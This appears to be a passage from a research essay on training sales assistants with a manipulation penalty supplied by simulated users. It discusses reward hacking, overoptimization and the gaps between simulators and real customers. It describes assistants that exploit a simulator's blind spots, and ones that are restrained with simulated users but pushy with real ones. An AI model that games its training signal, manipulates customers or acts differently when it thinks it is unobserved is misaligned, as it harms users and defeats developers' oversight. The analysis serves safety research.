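Utility is −1 for an item that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. At purchase, people rated the two assistants almost equally. The experiment used satisfaction as a reward and had no manipulation penalty, but a penalty measured at the end of the conversation would have the same gap.

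*RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a judgement. The model that simulates the outcome can work without seeing the conversation, so the assistant's words can't influence it. This works well when the outcome depends on recorded facts, such as a television's resolution. A habit or a grudge that forms over several months is harder to simulate. Training over longer horizons also gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, as Carroll and colleagues note; a recommender, for example, can't make somebody addicted in a single step.

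Finally, an assistant may notice differences between simulated and real users and manipulate the simulated ones less. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge model scored 998 real messages and a language model's version of each for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%.

Training only on simulated users doesn't reward the assistant for treating real users differently, because it never meets any during training. But it may still learn restraint only towards the kind of user it trained with and keep its old habits with people who write differently. The developer creates a direct incentive by also training on sales to real customers while applying the penalty only in simulation. The assistant then gets the most reward by being careful with simulated users and pushy with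 real ones. The same ability to tell users apart could let it save a tactic for the few people on whom it works.

### When the simulator overreacts

The measured penalty can also overstate manipulation, which can train the assistant out of giving honest warnings. Add a style D to the example, which honestly warns that long sessions can unsettle people who have panic attacks and advises starting with the short courses in the paid plan. Suppose its task reward is 1.2 and its actual manipulation is 0.1. With λ at 1, its total should be 1.1, the best of the four. But the warning frightens the simulated user, whose stated wishes change sharply, and the measured penalty is 0.4. D then scores 0.8, less than plain advice without the warning, so training removes it.

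Raising λ makes this worse. The useful warning (D) scores higher than A only when λ is below about 0.67, and A scores higher than the misleading remark (C) only when λ is above 5, so no single weight keeps the warning and also rules out the remark.

Emotion can cause the same error. If a user mentions a death in the family and a sympathetic reply sharply lifts the simulated user's mood, a penalty on changes in mood teaches the assistant to be cold. Ordinary recommendations could be penalized too. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models a game in which players pay to look inside baskets of prizes before choosing one. The models followed defaults and suggestions much more readily than people did, and showing them examples of human play didn't eliminate the difference. These are older models, and they were playing for themselves,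 not as simulated users. But if current simulators are also this suggestible, the sentence "most people in your position start with the monthly plan" would appear far more influential than it is.

A developer could easily miss this failure because the measured penalty falls. Actual manipulation may fall too, since an assistant that says little has few chances to manipulate anyone. Developers would notice the problem only if someone checked whether users still get the information they need.

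### Will training find the errors?

A tactic whose manipulative effect the simulator underestimates does no harm if training never reinforces it. The policy learns to exploit the simulator only if the simulator makes errors, the policy can produce the replies that trigger them, those replies receive higher reward than the alternatives, and training continues long enough to reinforce them.

Simulators clearly make errors. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users and in 82.4–84.4% when leading language models played the user. But an error can mislead training only if it reverses a ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, as the simulator does with C and A.

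Some omissions are safe by this test. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse job above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A simulator could likewise overlook a minor tactic without harm if it registered the more important ones. However, Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a policy can mix actions in any proportion, as language models do with replies, a reward is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all alike. Any other reward ranks some worse policy above a better one, but the theorem doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse.

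The effect of optimising a measured score also depends on the kind of error in it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a measured score that equals the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so the true score keeps rising with the measured one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise with occasional very large values can instead make the highest-scoring options worse on average as their scores rise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes the opposite case, where the true goal varies more at the extremes than the error does and optimisation stays useful. In the meditation app, the error is tied to the task reward rather than random. C sells because it influences people in a way that the simulator can't detect, and this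 influence causes both the high task reward and the negative error.

The policy also has to produce answers that trigger the error before it can learn to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues found that the small model they planned to train produced any of 14 known judge-fooling patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In three control runs of 300 steps, it never learned to exploit one. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples that contained them. The model then learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it learned to exploit had the highest "exposure", which is how often the starting model produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The pattern that the judge wrongly accepted most often was the first one exploited in only six.

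Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be riskier. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one, because the more accurate judge was more easily fooled by the particular strings the model produced.

An assistant limited to a short list of reviewed replies, like the recommender with its six slates, might never reach a blind spot. An assistant that writes freely is far more likely to produce subtle flattery than a model is to answer a maths problem with a lone brace. The experiment used one small model and known patterns, so it doesn't show how often a larger model would discover new ones.

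Reaching an error isn't enough for a model to learn to exploit it if other replies earn as much reward. In the same experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The model already earned rewards for correct answers on easy problems, so an accepted trick scored little above the average of its group. The training algorithm gave the trick about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems. For the meditation app, this suggests that the danger is greatest with customers who are rarely persuaded by honest advice. If plain advice sold as well as style C, C would have a lower total than A and would disappear during training. The same would happen if the task reward measured what users want instead of what the company sells. Training would still reward a soothing disclaimer that lowers the reading, but there would be no sales pressure for the disclaimer to hide.

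Developers partly control how long training takes. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern took hold after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times, which can happen quickly with 256 answers per step. Blocking a pattern that had taken hold in an earlier run delayed the next by only 10 or 20 steps, so a developer who forbids one misleading remark may soon face another.

The usual penalty on KL divergence also limits how far training can move the policy from its starting point. If the penalty's weight is β, the best policy multiplies each style's starting probability by exp(total/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, C's share grows from 10% to 15% when β is 1, and to 88% when β is 0.1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why limiting this movement can help. If a measure correlates with the true aim under the starting policy's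 behaviour, optimising the measure can still improve the true aim, provided the policy stays close to that behaviour as measured by a divergence related to KL. But a strong KL penalty would also limit the move away from B.

Stopping early would work if the developer knew when to stop, but the measured penalty doesn't show when, because it improves all the way from the starting mix to C alone. Muratore and colleagues built a stopping rule for robots that tests each candidate controller on freshly sampled simulators and estimates how much better a controller trained on those simulators would do. Training stops when the gap is small. The rule assumes that reality falls within the range of the simulators, which is reasonable when the unknowns are masses and friction. If none of the simulated users respond to a certain kind of flattery, freshly sampled users won't either, and the gap will look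 small however much the assistant relies on that flattery.

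## How does the risk compare with reward-model overoptimization?

Training against a reward model has a similar weakness. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores in place of human judgement. The scores contain errors, and training can exploit them. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps improving while the replies get worse by the standard it is meant to measure, which is called *overoptimization*. Researchers have studied this in detail, and their results give a first idea of what a long training run against a flawed simulator might do.

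### The overoptimization curve

Researchers need the true score at every stage of training to see when it has gone too far, but human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label which reply was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score and recorded the gold score throughout, without using it in training.

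Gao and colleagues plotted the gold and proxy scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, taken over the trained policy's replies. In the three-style example, an assistant that goes from using the misleading remark in 10% of conversations to using it in all of them has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, counting only the choice of style.

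With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the real score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

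The best stopping point follows from setting the slope to zero:

α − β log *d* − β = 0, so *d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance the gain is β*d*. The gain returns to zero where log *d* = α/β, which is always *e* (about 2.7) times as far out as the peak. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4:

| *d* | KL divergence | Gain in real score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
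| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. For any α and β, stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the peak gain, while stopping at twice the best distance keeps 61%.

The experiment is four years old and used GPT-3 models, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the exact numbers. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so size alone did not make the problem worse. But the researchers warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

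A newer study asks how the curve depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They showed mathematically, for a simplified model of the problem, that the real gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the policy is moving further than the data can guide it. The allowance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by just 40%.

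In their tests, the smallest proxy's peak gains fitted √log *M* very well (R² = 0.992), although plain log *M* did almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, without training a policy or consulting people, so the rule still needs testing in an ordinary training run.

The same curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of them on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the 2022 formula fitted the results. Runs with loose KL limits did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. For two of the methods, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs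 of replies was almost unrelated to the quality of its own summaries. Even sampling several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one can produce the same rise and fall, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Overfitting and overoptimization

A policy can also do well in training without improving elsewhere. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that in *overfitting*, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model does get better at what the score measures, but improving the score no longer serves the aim. An assistant could therefore earn a low penalty with simulated users that weren't used in training and still be overoptimized.

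Overoptimization is worse than overfitting for the people who use the assistant. If an assistant has only overfitted to its simulated users, the measured penalty falls while actual manipulation stays the same. The company has wasted its effort and gained false confidence, but its customers are no worse off. With overoptimization, actual manipulation rises above its starting level, as it did in the three-style example.

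Experiments on other tasks show both outcomes. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, using language models to score the conversations. Its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people used it for writing tasks, they preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, so the training had neither improved its replies nor made them worse. An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the same untrained assistant, so the failure came from the choice of simulator.

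In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's average proxy reward rose from −0.350 at training step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Later in training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

A wider variety of simulated customers should help if the assistant has learned the habits of a few personas. It would help much less if the assistant is exploiting a blind spot that all the personas share, so the two failures probably need different remedies.

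### What changes when a simulator supplies the penalty

The proxy in the 2022 experiment only scored a finished reply. A user simulator also writes half of the conversation, so a mistake in one turn alters everything that comes after it. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far this can distort the total reward. Suppose each turn can earn at most *R*, and the simulator's replies differ from a real user's by an amount δ at every turn. Over *H* turns, the gap between simulated and real reward is at most

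*R*δ · *H*(*H* + 1)/2

This comes to 15*R*δ for five turns and 55*R*δ for ten. The sum grows with the square of the number of turns because an early error affects the reward at every later turn. If the developer calculates the penalty only once, at the end, the same argument gives a limit proportional to *H*. That step is an inference, but it suggests that errors would compound less with a single final measurement. Both limits are worst cases, and a later exchange may correct an earlier mistake.

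Suh and colleagues saw errors build up in practice. They compared an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator to one trained with a fine-tuned simulator. When the two assistants talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between them widened as conversations got longer. With the role-playing simulator, the gap stayed about the same, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the widening.

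Some ways of building a simulator make compounding worse. Developers often take old conversations, label each one by how it ended, and train a simulator to write the user's turns to match the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails with a new assistant. A user labelled "frustrated" may have become frustrated because the old assistant was unhelpful, but a simulator given that label will write angry messages even when the new assistant answers perfectly.

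In one of their examples, an assistant that always recommends the right product should make a sale 80% of the time. But the simulator was built from logs in which the old assistant was right half the time, so it still predicts 50%. They also prove that under certain conditions the error multiplies from turn to turn. For manipulation, this probably means that a simulated user labelled "satisfied customer" would stay satisfied however hard the new assistant pushed. The developer can avoid this by specifying only traits that exist before the conversation, such as how patient the user is.

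The risk is larger than with a reward model because the simulator takes part in the conversation. An assistant can also steer the conversation towards situations that the simulator handles badly, which Suh and colleagues identify as a danger even for fine-tuned simulators. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few further turns. This would limit the errors but also hide manipulation that takes many turns to work.

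An assistant can gain only a limited amount by lowering its measured penalty, because the penalty can't fall below zero. If the average penalty starts at 0.3, lowering it can add at most 0.3λ to the average reward, where λ is the penalty's weight. A reward model's score, by contrast, usually has no upper limit, so training can always look for outputs that score higher.

A bound of this kind rules out one extreme failure, in which a policy collects a huge reward while barely changing and without improving at all. This can happen with the rewards studied in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whose errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose a reward model gives a meaningless string a score of 10,000, and the starting policy produces that string once in a million replies. A policy that produces it once in a thousand replies gains about 10 points on average, with a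 KL divergence of only about 0.006. If a penalty can never exceed 1, the same change in behaviour could reduce the weighted penalty by at most λ/1000.

So the floor reduces the risk, at least from bizarre replies that exist only to trigger an error. It does much less to prevent ordinary sales tactics, because once the measured penalty is near zero, the task reward is still higher for whichever tactic sells more. This follows from the form of the reward, but the amount of manipulation depends on which tactics the simulator fails to detect.

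The errors also come from a different source. A reward model learns from a limited sample of preferences, so more comparisons slowly make it more accurate. A role-playing simulator has no such sample, and its errors come mainly from misrepresenting people, so running it more times repeats them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* notes in its review of earlier work that language models tend to slip back into an assistant's manner when they play users, writing long, polite messages full of explanation.

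Simulating users with a larger model may not help. When Suh and colleagues used a bigger model for role-playing, the assistants trained with it did not improve significantly. But enlarging their fine-tuned simulator raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real users' requests, scored by language models. Phan and colleagues also found that a simulator with only 9 billion parameters, trained partly on human conversations, was better for training assistants than GPT-5.5. The assistants trained with it did better with all nine user models that the researchers had kept out of training.

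The risk is larger for role-playing simulators because the usual remedy, collecting more of the same data, is unavailable. Fine-tuning the simulator on real users' conversations makes the problem more like that of a reward model. This may not help with manipulation, though, because chat logs record what users wrote and seldom what the conversation led them to believe.

A developer may also build the simulator and the assistant from the same base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, sharing an architecture raised this agreement by about 8 percentage points. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially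 those from their own family.

We can infer that a simulator related to the assistant may miss the half-truths the assistant tends to produce, which would make the risk larger. But reward models may have a similar problem. In the 2022 experiment, the policy, the proxy and the gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture, so the curve may already include some shared errors. Using a simulator from another company might not solve the problem, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider.

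The last difference, and the hardest to repair, is that people can report which reply they prefer but often fail to notice manipulation. A developer can check a reward model by showing people two replies and asking which they prefer, but a check for manipulation has to compare people's beliefs or choices with a baseline. Even for preferences, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose a reply that only appears to give them what they want, a gap their experiment could not measure. Manipulation can create that appearance.

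The lack of ground truth makes the risk larger. Aouad and colleagues could score 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in all, because they used a gold model to do it. No developer could measure actual manipulation on that scale, so the assistant might pass its best point and keep getting worse without anyone having the data to see it.

### KL limits and early stopping

In the 2022 experiment, a penalty on KL divergence made training settle at a shorter distance *d*, which had the same effect as stopping early. It did not produce a better policy at any given distance. Gao and colleagues add that this result may depend on their training settings. Without the penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the length of training, so if the formula holds, training for 2.7 times the ideal length loses the entire gain.

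A KL limit can therefore protect an assistant from the worst of the decline, and it should be cautious because overshooting does more harm than stopping short. The limit is hard to choose because the best distance depends exponentially on α/β. With α at 1, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 106 when β is 0.3, 20 when β is 0.4, and 7 when β is 0.5. A modest error in estimating the simulator's robustness could make the limit several times too loose.

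The rule from Aouad and colleagues is hard to apply here because it requires the number of human comparisons, and it isn't obvious what number to use for a role-playing simulator. Simulated conversations shouldn't count, since they contain no new information about what people think or feel.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change a great deal without affecting any score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a lot. In the three-style example, switching completely to the misleading remark took a KL divergence of only 2.3. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* lost a third of its accuracy while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a developer would have been wrong to conclude from that figure that the model had barely changed. The figure may not be comparable with the others, because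 training software often averages KL divergence over words or word fragments, and the total for a long answer would then be much larger.

Early stopping needs a second measure that shows when the real outcome has begun to decline. For reward models, developers can get one by splitting their human data. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers trained one reward model on each half of a set of preferences, then used only one of them to train a language model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score no longer appeared in the other's.

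The equivalent here is a held-out simulator, which the developer uses only for testing. It can reveal that an assistant has adapted to quirks of the training simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulator that gave nearly the same answers every time kept earning high rewards, while its performance with a different simulator declined. A developer tracking performance with the second simulator could have stopped training when the decline began. Making the training simulator's replies more random reduced the problem.

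Such readings are rough, however. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested the same assistant with different models playing the user, and the assistant's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in that role. A penalty's absolute level therefore means little, so a developer has to track how it changes over time. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a small study with single training runs, compared two simulators as training partners and found that the better one depended on which simulator was used for testing and when training stopped. If the held-out simulator has the same blind spot as the training simulator, both penalties will fall while actual manipulation rises.

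The form of the reward suggests another warning sign, though no one appears to have tested it. When the measured penalty has levelled off near zero and sales are still climbing, the penalty no longer has much effect on the assistant's behaviour. The assistant may have found better explanations, or tactics that the simulator doesn't register. It would be sensible to pause training then and study the newest replies.

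Fresh human data can help more than a limit because it changes the curve. According to Gao and colleagues, dividing the distance *d* into *k* equal stretches, each with a proxy trained on fresh labels, should add β*d* log *k* to the real gain, if α and β stay the same in every stretch. In the illustrative case, a policy that reaches *d* = 12.2 in one stretch ends with no real gain, but it ends with a gain of 3.4 if the proxy is retrained on new labels halfway (*k* = 2). New labels don't remove errors that people make every time they label. For a manipulation penalty, the new data would have to record how conversations changed people's beliefs and choices, because another round of satisfaction ratings could contain the same mistakes as the last.

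## Do simulated users respond to influence as people do?

A manipulation penalty is only as accurate as the simulated users' reactions. Several studies from 2026 compared those reactions with real people's. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the number a penalty depends on, the change in a person's belief over a conversation.

### Predicting how far people move

In the PUPPET study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the question about mental health apps, the statement was "Paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices".

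The researchers assigned people at random to six conditions. In four of them, the assistant had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other two, it had no hidden incentive and no such instructions. Within each group, some assistants received a profile of the person and some did not.

Ratings moved by 15.8 points on average, some up and some down. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive were about twice as likely to move towards the belief that served it. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants gave almost the same average change. The researchers avoided high-stakes topics. They also took the second rating straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

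They then ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations to see whether higher scores went with larger changes in belief. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached only 0.14. The detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is their purpose, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much a conversation influenced someone.

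Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the second rating directly. Errors are in points on the 100-point scale, and a positive average bias means the model's predictions were too high on average.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
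| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations make the predictions look more useful than they are. They show that people with larger predicted changes tended to change more, but not that the predicted amounts were right. Predicting no change for anybody would have been wrong by 15.8 points on average, because that was the average change. Only GPT-4o clearly did better, and by just 1.5 points.

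Giving the models each person's age, job, personality scores and values didn't consistently improve their predictions, so writing more detailed personas may not make a simulator much more accurate. Accuracy also varied with the kind of influence. GPT-4o did best when the assistant had a harmful incentive and a profile of the person, with a correlation of 0.54. All four models did worst when the assistant had a profile and a benign incentive, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that influence is easier to predict when it is more overt. If so, simulators are least reliable for subtle tactics, which are the most important ones for a penalty to catch.

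### Predicting a change and playing the person

In PUPPET, each model acted as a research analyst. It read the finished conversation, saw the person's first rating and predicted the second.

The analyst's task is easier than a user simulator's in one respect, because the transcript contains the real person's replies. If someone writes "I'd never thought of it like that", their rating has probably moved. A simulator has only the assistant's messages and its own invented replies. We therefore can't infer from the correlations in PUPPET how well a role-playing simulator would do, and it could easily do worse.

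The model's point of view also matters. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view, with the model playing the poster in one version and judging as an outside observer in the other.

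All eight models accepted fewer arguments as observers than when they played the poster. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 37.6% of its judgements accepted an argument that had failed with the real person, and in 8.0% rejected one that had worked. As an observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. A developer could therefore turn an oversensitive simulator into an insensitive one just by rewording the prompt.

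### Which arguments work

Models playing the poster agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Part of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task and the way the data are labeled. People would also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind, and the data count a reply as a failure even if the poster changed their mind later in the same thread. But some of the errors followed a pattern, and the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

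The gap between posters and models was largest for replies that relied on emotion alone. These replies changed the minds of 41.7% of posters, but the models accepted only 24.3% of them on average. The sample had only about 60 such replies, or roughly 1% of the total, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise, personal experience or an authoritative source. Replies that combined these with logic and emotion persuaded 57.1% of people and 65.9% of models, a comparison based on about 900 replies. People were also more receptive to replies that brought in new material, while the models were more receptive to those that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on the models.

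Human data from Moore and colleagues support the finding on credibility. Messages that relied on authority were associated with less persuasion, both among 32 people who debated with GPT-5 and in 750 debates from an earlier study. Emotional language had no clear effect on persuasion in either dataset. The evidence that simulators overrate credibility is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underrate emotion.

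If both patterns carry over to sales conversations, the meditation app's penalty would be too low for "Imagine being calm, for once, when your daughter gets home from school" and too high for "A sleep researcher designed this course", even if the claim about the researcher is true and relevant. The assistant could lower its penalty by leaving out the researcher and mentioning the daughter, which would put more pressure on real customers. The forum is imperfect evidence about sales conversations, because its members have asked strangers to argue with them and nobody is selling anything.

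### Customers who don't leave

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who are parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a simulator write the customer's next message. The simulator had the same conversation history as the real customer, plus a profile of the customer. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

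The simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 steps too keen for those who eventually did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of their messages, compared with 40.1% in the simulation. In one case, a real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?". The simulator didn't produce false purchases, though, because the share of messages that showed a customer about to buy stayed at 4.3%.

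The error depended on what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, real customers weighed up the purchase in 45% of their messages, compared with 75% for simulated customers. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost the same.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This nearly eliminated the average error, from 0.24 steps to −0.04, but made the simulated buyers too reluctant. The gap between the errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulated customers became less interested overall, but the simulator got no better at predicting which customers would lose interest, so a developer who checked only the average error would have wrongly concluded that the prompt had worked.

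The study covers one service in one culture, and a language model assigned the steps on the scale. The gap remained when Chen replaced either the simulator or the labelling model with one from a different company.

Zhou and colleagues found similar eagerness in English. Their 451 participants took the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers. The researchers scored each of 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, task outcomes and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

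The simulators made the assistant's work easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

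As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 also rated conversations higher overall than the people who had just had them, by 18% of the rating scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower. In a small test, a prompt based on these findings made some features more human but lowered the simulator's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in τ-bench played customers with goals the researchers had assigned, such as returning a pair of shoes, so they had no reason to lose interest halfway through. Chen's study is better evidence on whether a simulator responds realistically to sales pressure, because its customers were spending their own money and could walk away.

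### Simulators with explicit beliefs

A developer can give the simulator a separate record of what a person believes, instead of asking a language model to act like that person. Moore and colleagues built such a simulator around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span.

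Each time the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each one concerns. Fixed equations then raise or lower the probabilities of those beliefs. How far they move depends on how relevant and strong the argument is, and on whether the simulated person responds more to logic, emotion or authority. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

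The researchers compared this simulator with two ordinary role-playing ones, one of which had the network's structure described in its prompt. They tested the simulators with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. In both role-playing simulators, this repetition shifted agreement more than real arguments from GPT-5 did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated person's agreement at about 3%, while repetition raised it to 92%. In the Bayesian simulator, repetition shifted agreement less than argument did.

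The choice of simulator therefore changed which persuader looked best. Five of the six persuaders were leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the sixth only repeated the claim. The sixth came first with one role-playing simulator, second with the other and last with the Bayesian one. Moore and colleagues warn against using simulators as training objectives because an unrealistic one can favour the wrong strategies.

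Role-playing simulators were also easier to persuade in one direction than the other. Arguments could move the simulator with the network in its prompt from near-total opposition to letting felons vote to strong support, but not from support to opposition. Across 27 topics, the average difference between the effects of arguing for and against a claim was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 for this simulator, 0.15 for the plain role-playing one and 0.08 for the Bayesian one.

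It is less clear that the Bayesian simulator resembles real people. A language model rated the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for both role-playing simulators. But when the researchers gave each simulator a real person's starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with that person's, the three were almost equally accurate. The test covered a single topic, and the researchers treat it as a pilot. They didn't try the repetitive persuader on people, so the claim that people would ignore it is plausible but untested.

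A simulator can also be too rational. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuader could get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target was either a bot that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned preferences, or a person playing the same role. When OpenAI's o3 model was the persuader and couldn't see the target's preferences, it succeeded with the bot in 6% of games and with people in 51%.

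The comparison is rough because only 43 games with people remained after exclusions, and people may have volunteered information that the bot did not. Even so, a developer who tested only on the bot would have concluded that o3 could hardly persuade anyone.

Some developers train simulators to resist pressure. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for spotting and countering traps, because they wanted a tough negotiating partner for sales agents. They tested it on 220 examples of 11 tactics, including false urgency and appeals to money already spent. A judge model scored its strategy at 74.5, compared with 52.9 for the model it was built from. The tests measured how skilfully the simulator resists, but not whether real customers would resist as skilfully. If real customers are easier to pressure, a penalty based on this simulator would miss much of the midnight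 deadline's effect on them.

Such a simulator could still simulate the informed user in the baseline. But the developer would need a more typical simulator for the actual user, because the distance between two resistant simulators would be close to zero.

### Telling simulated users from real ones

People can find it hard to tell a well-trained simulator from a real user. Wang and colleagues trained a simulator by rewarding it for replies that a judge model classified as the real user's. They showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked which one the real user had written. People chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, for Reddit discussions.

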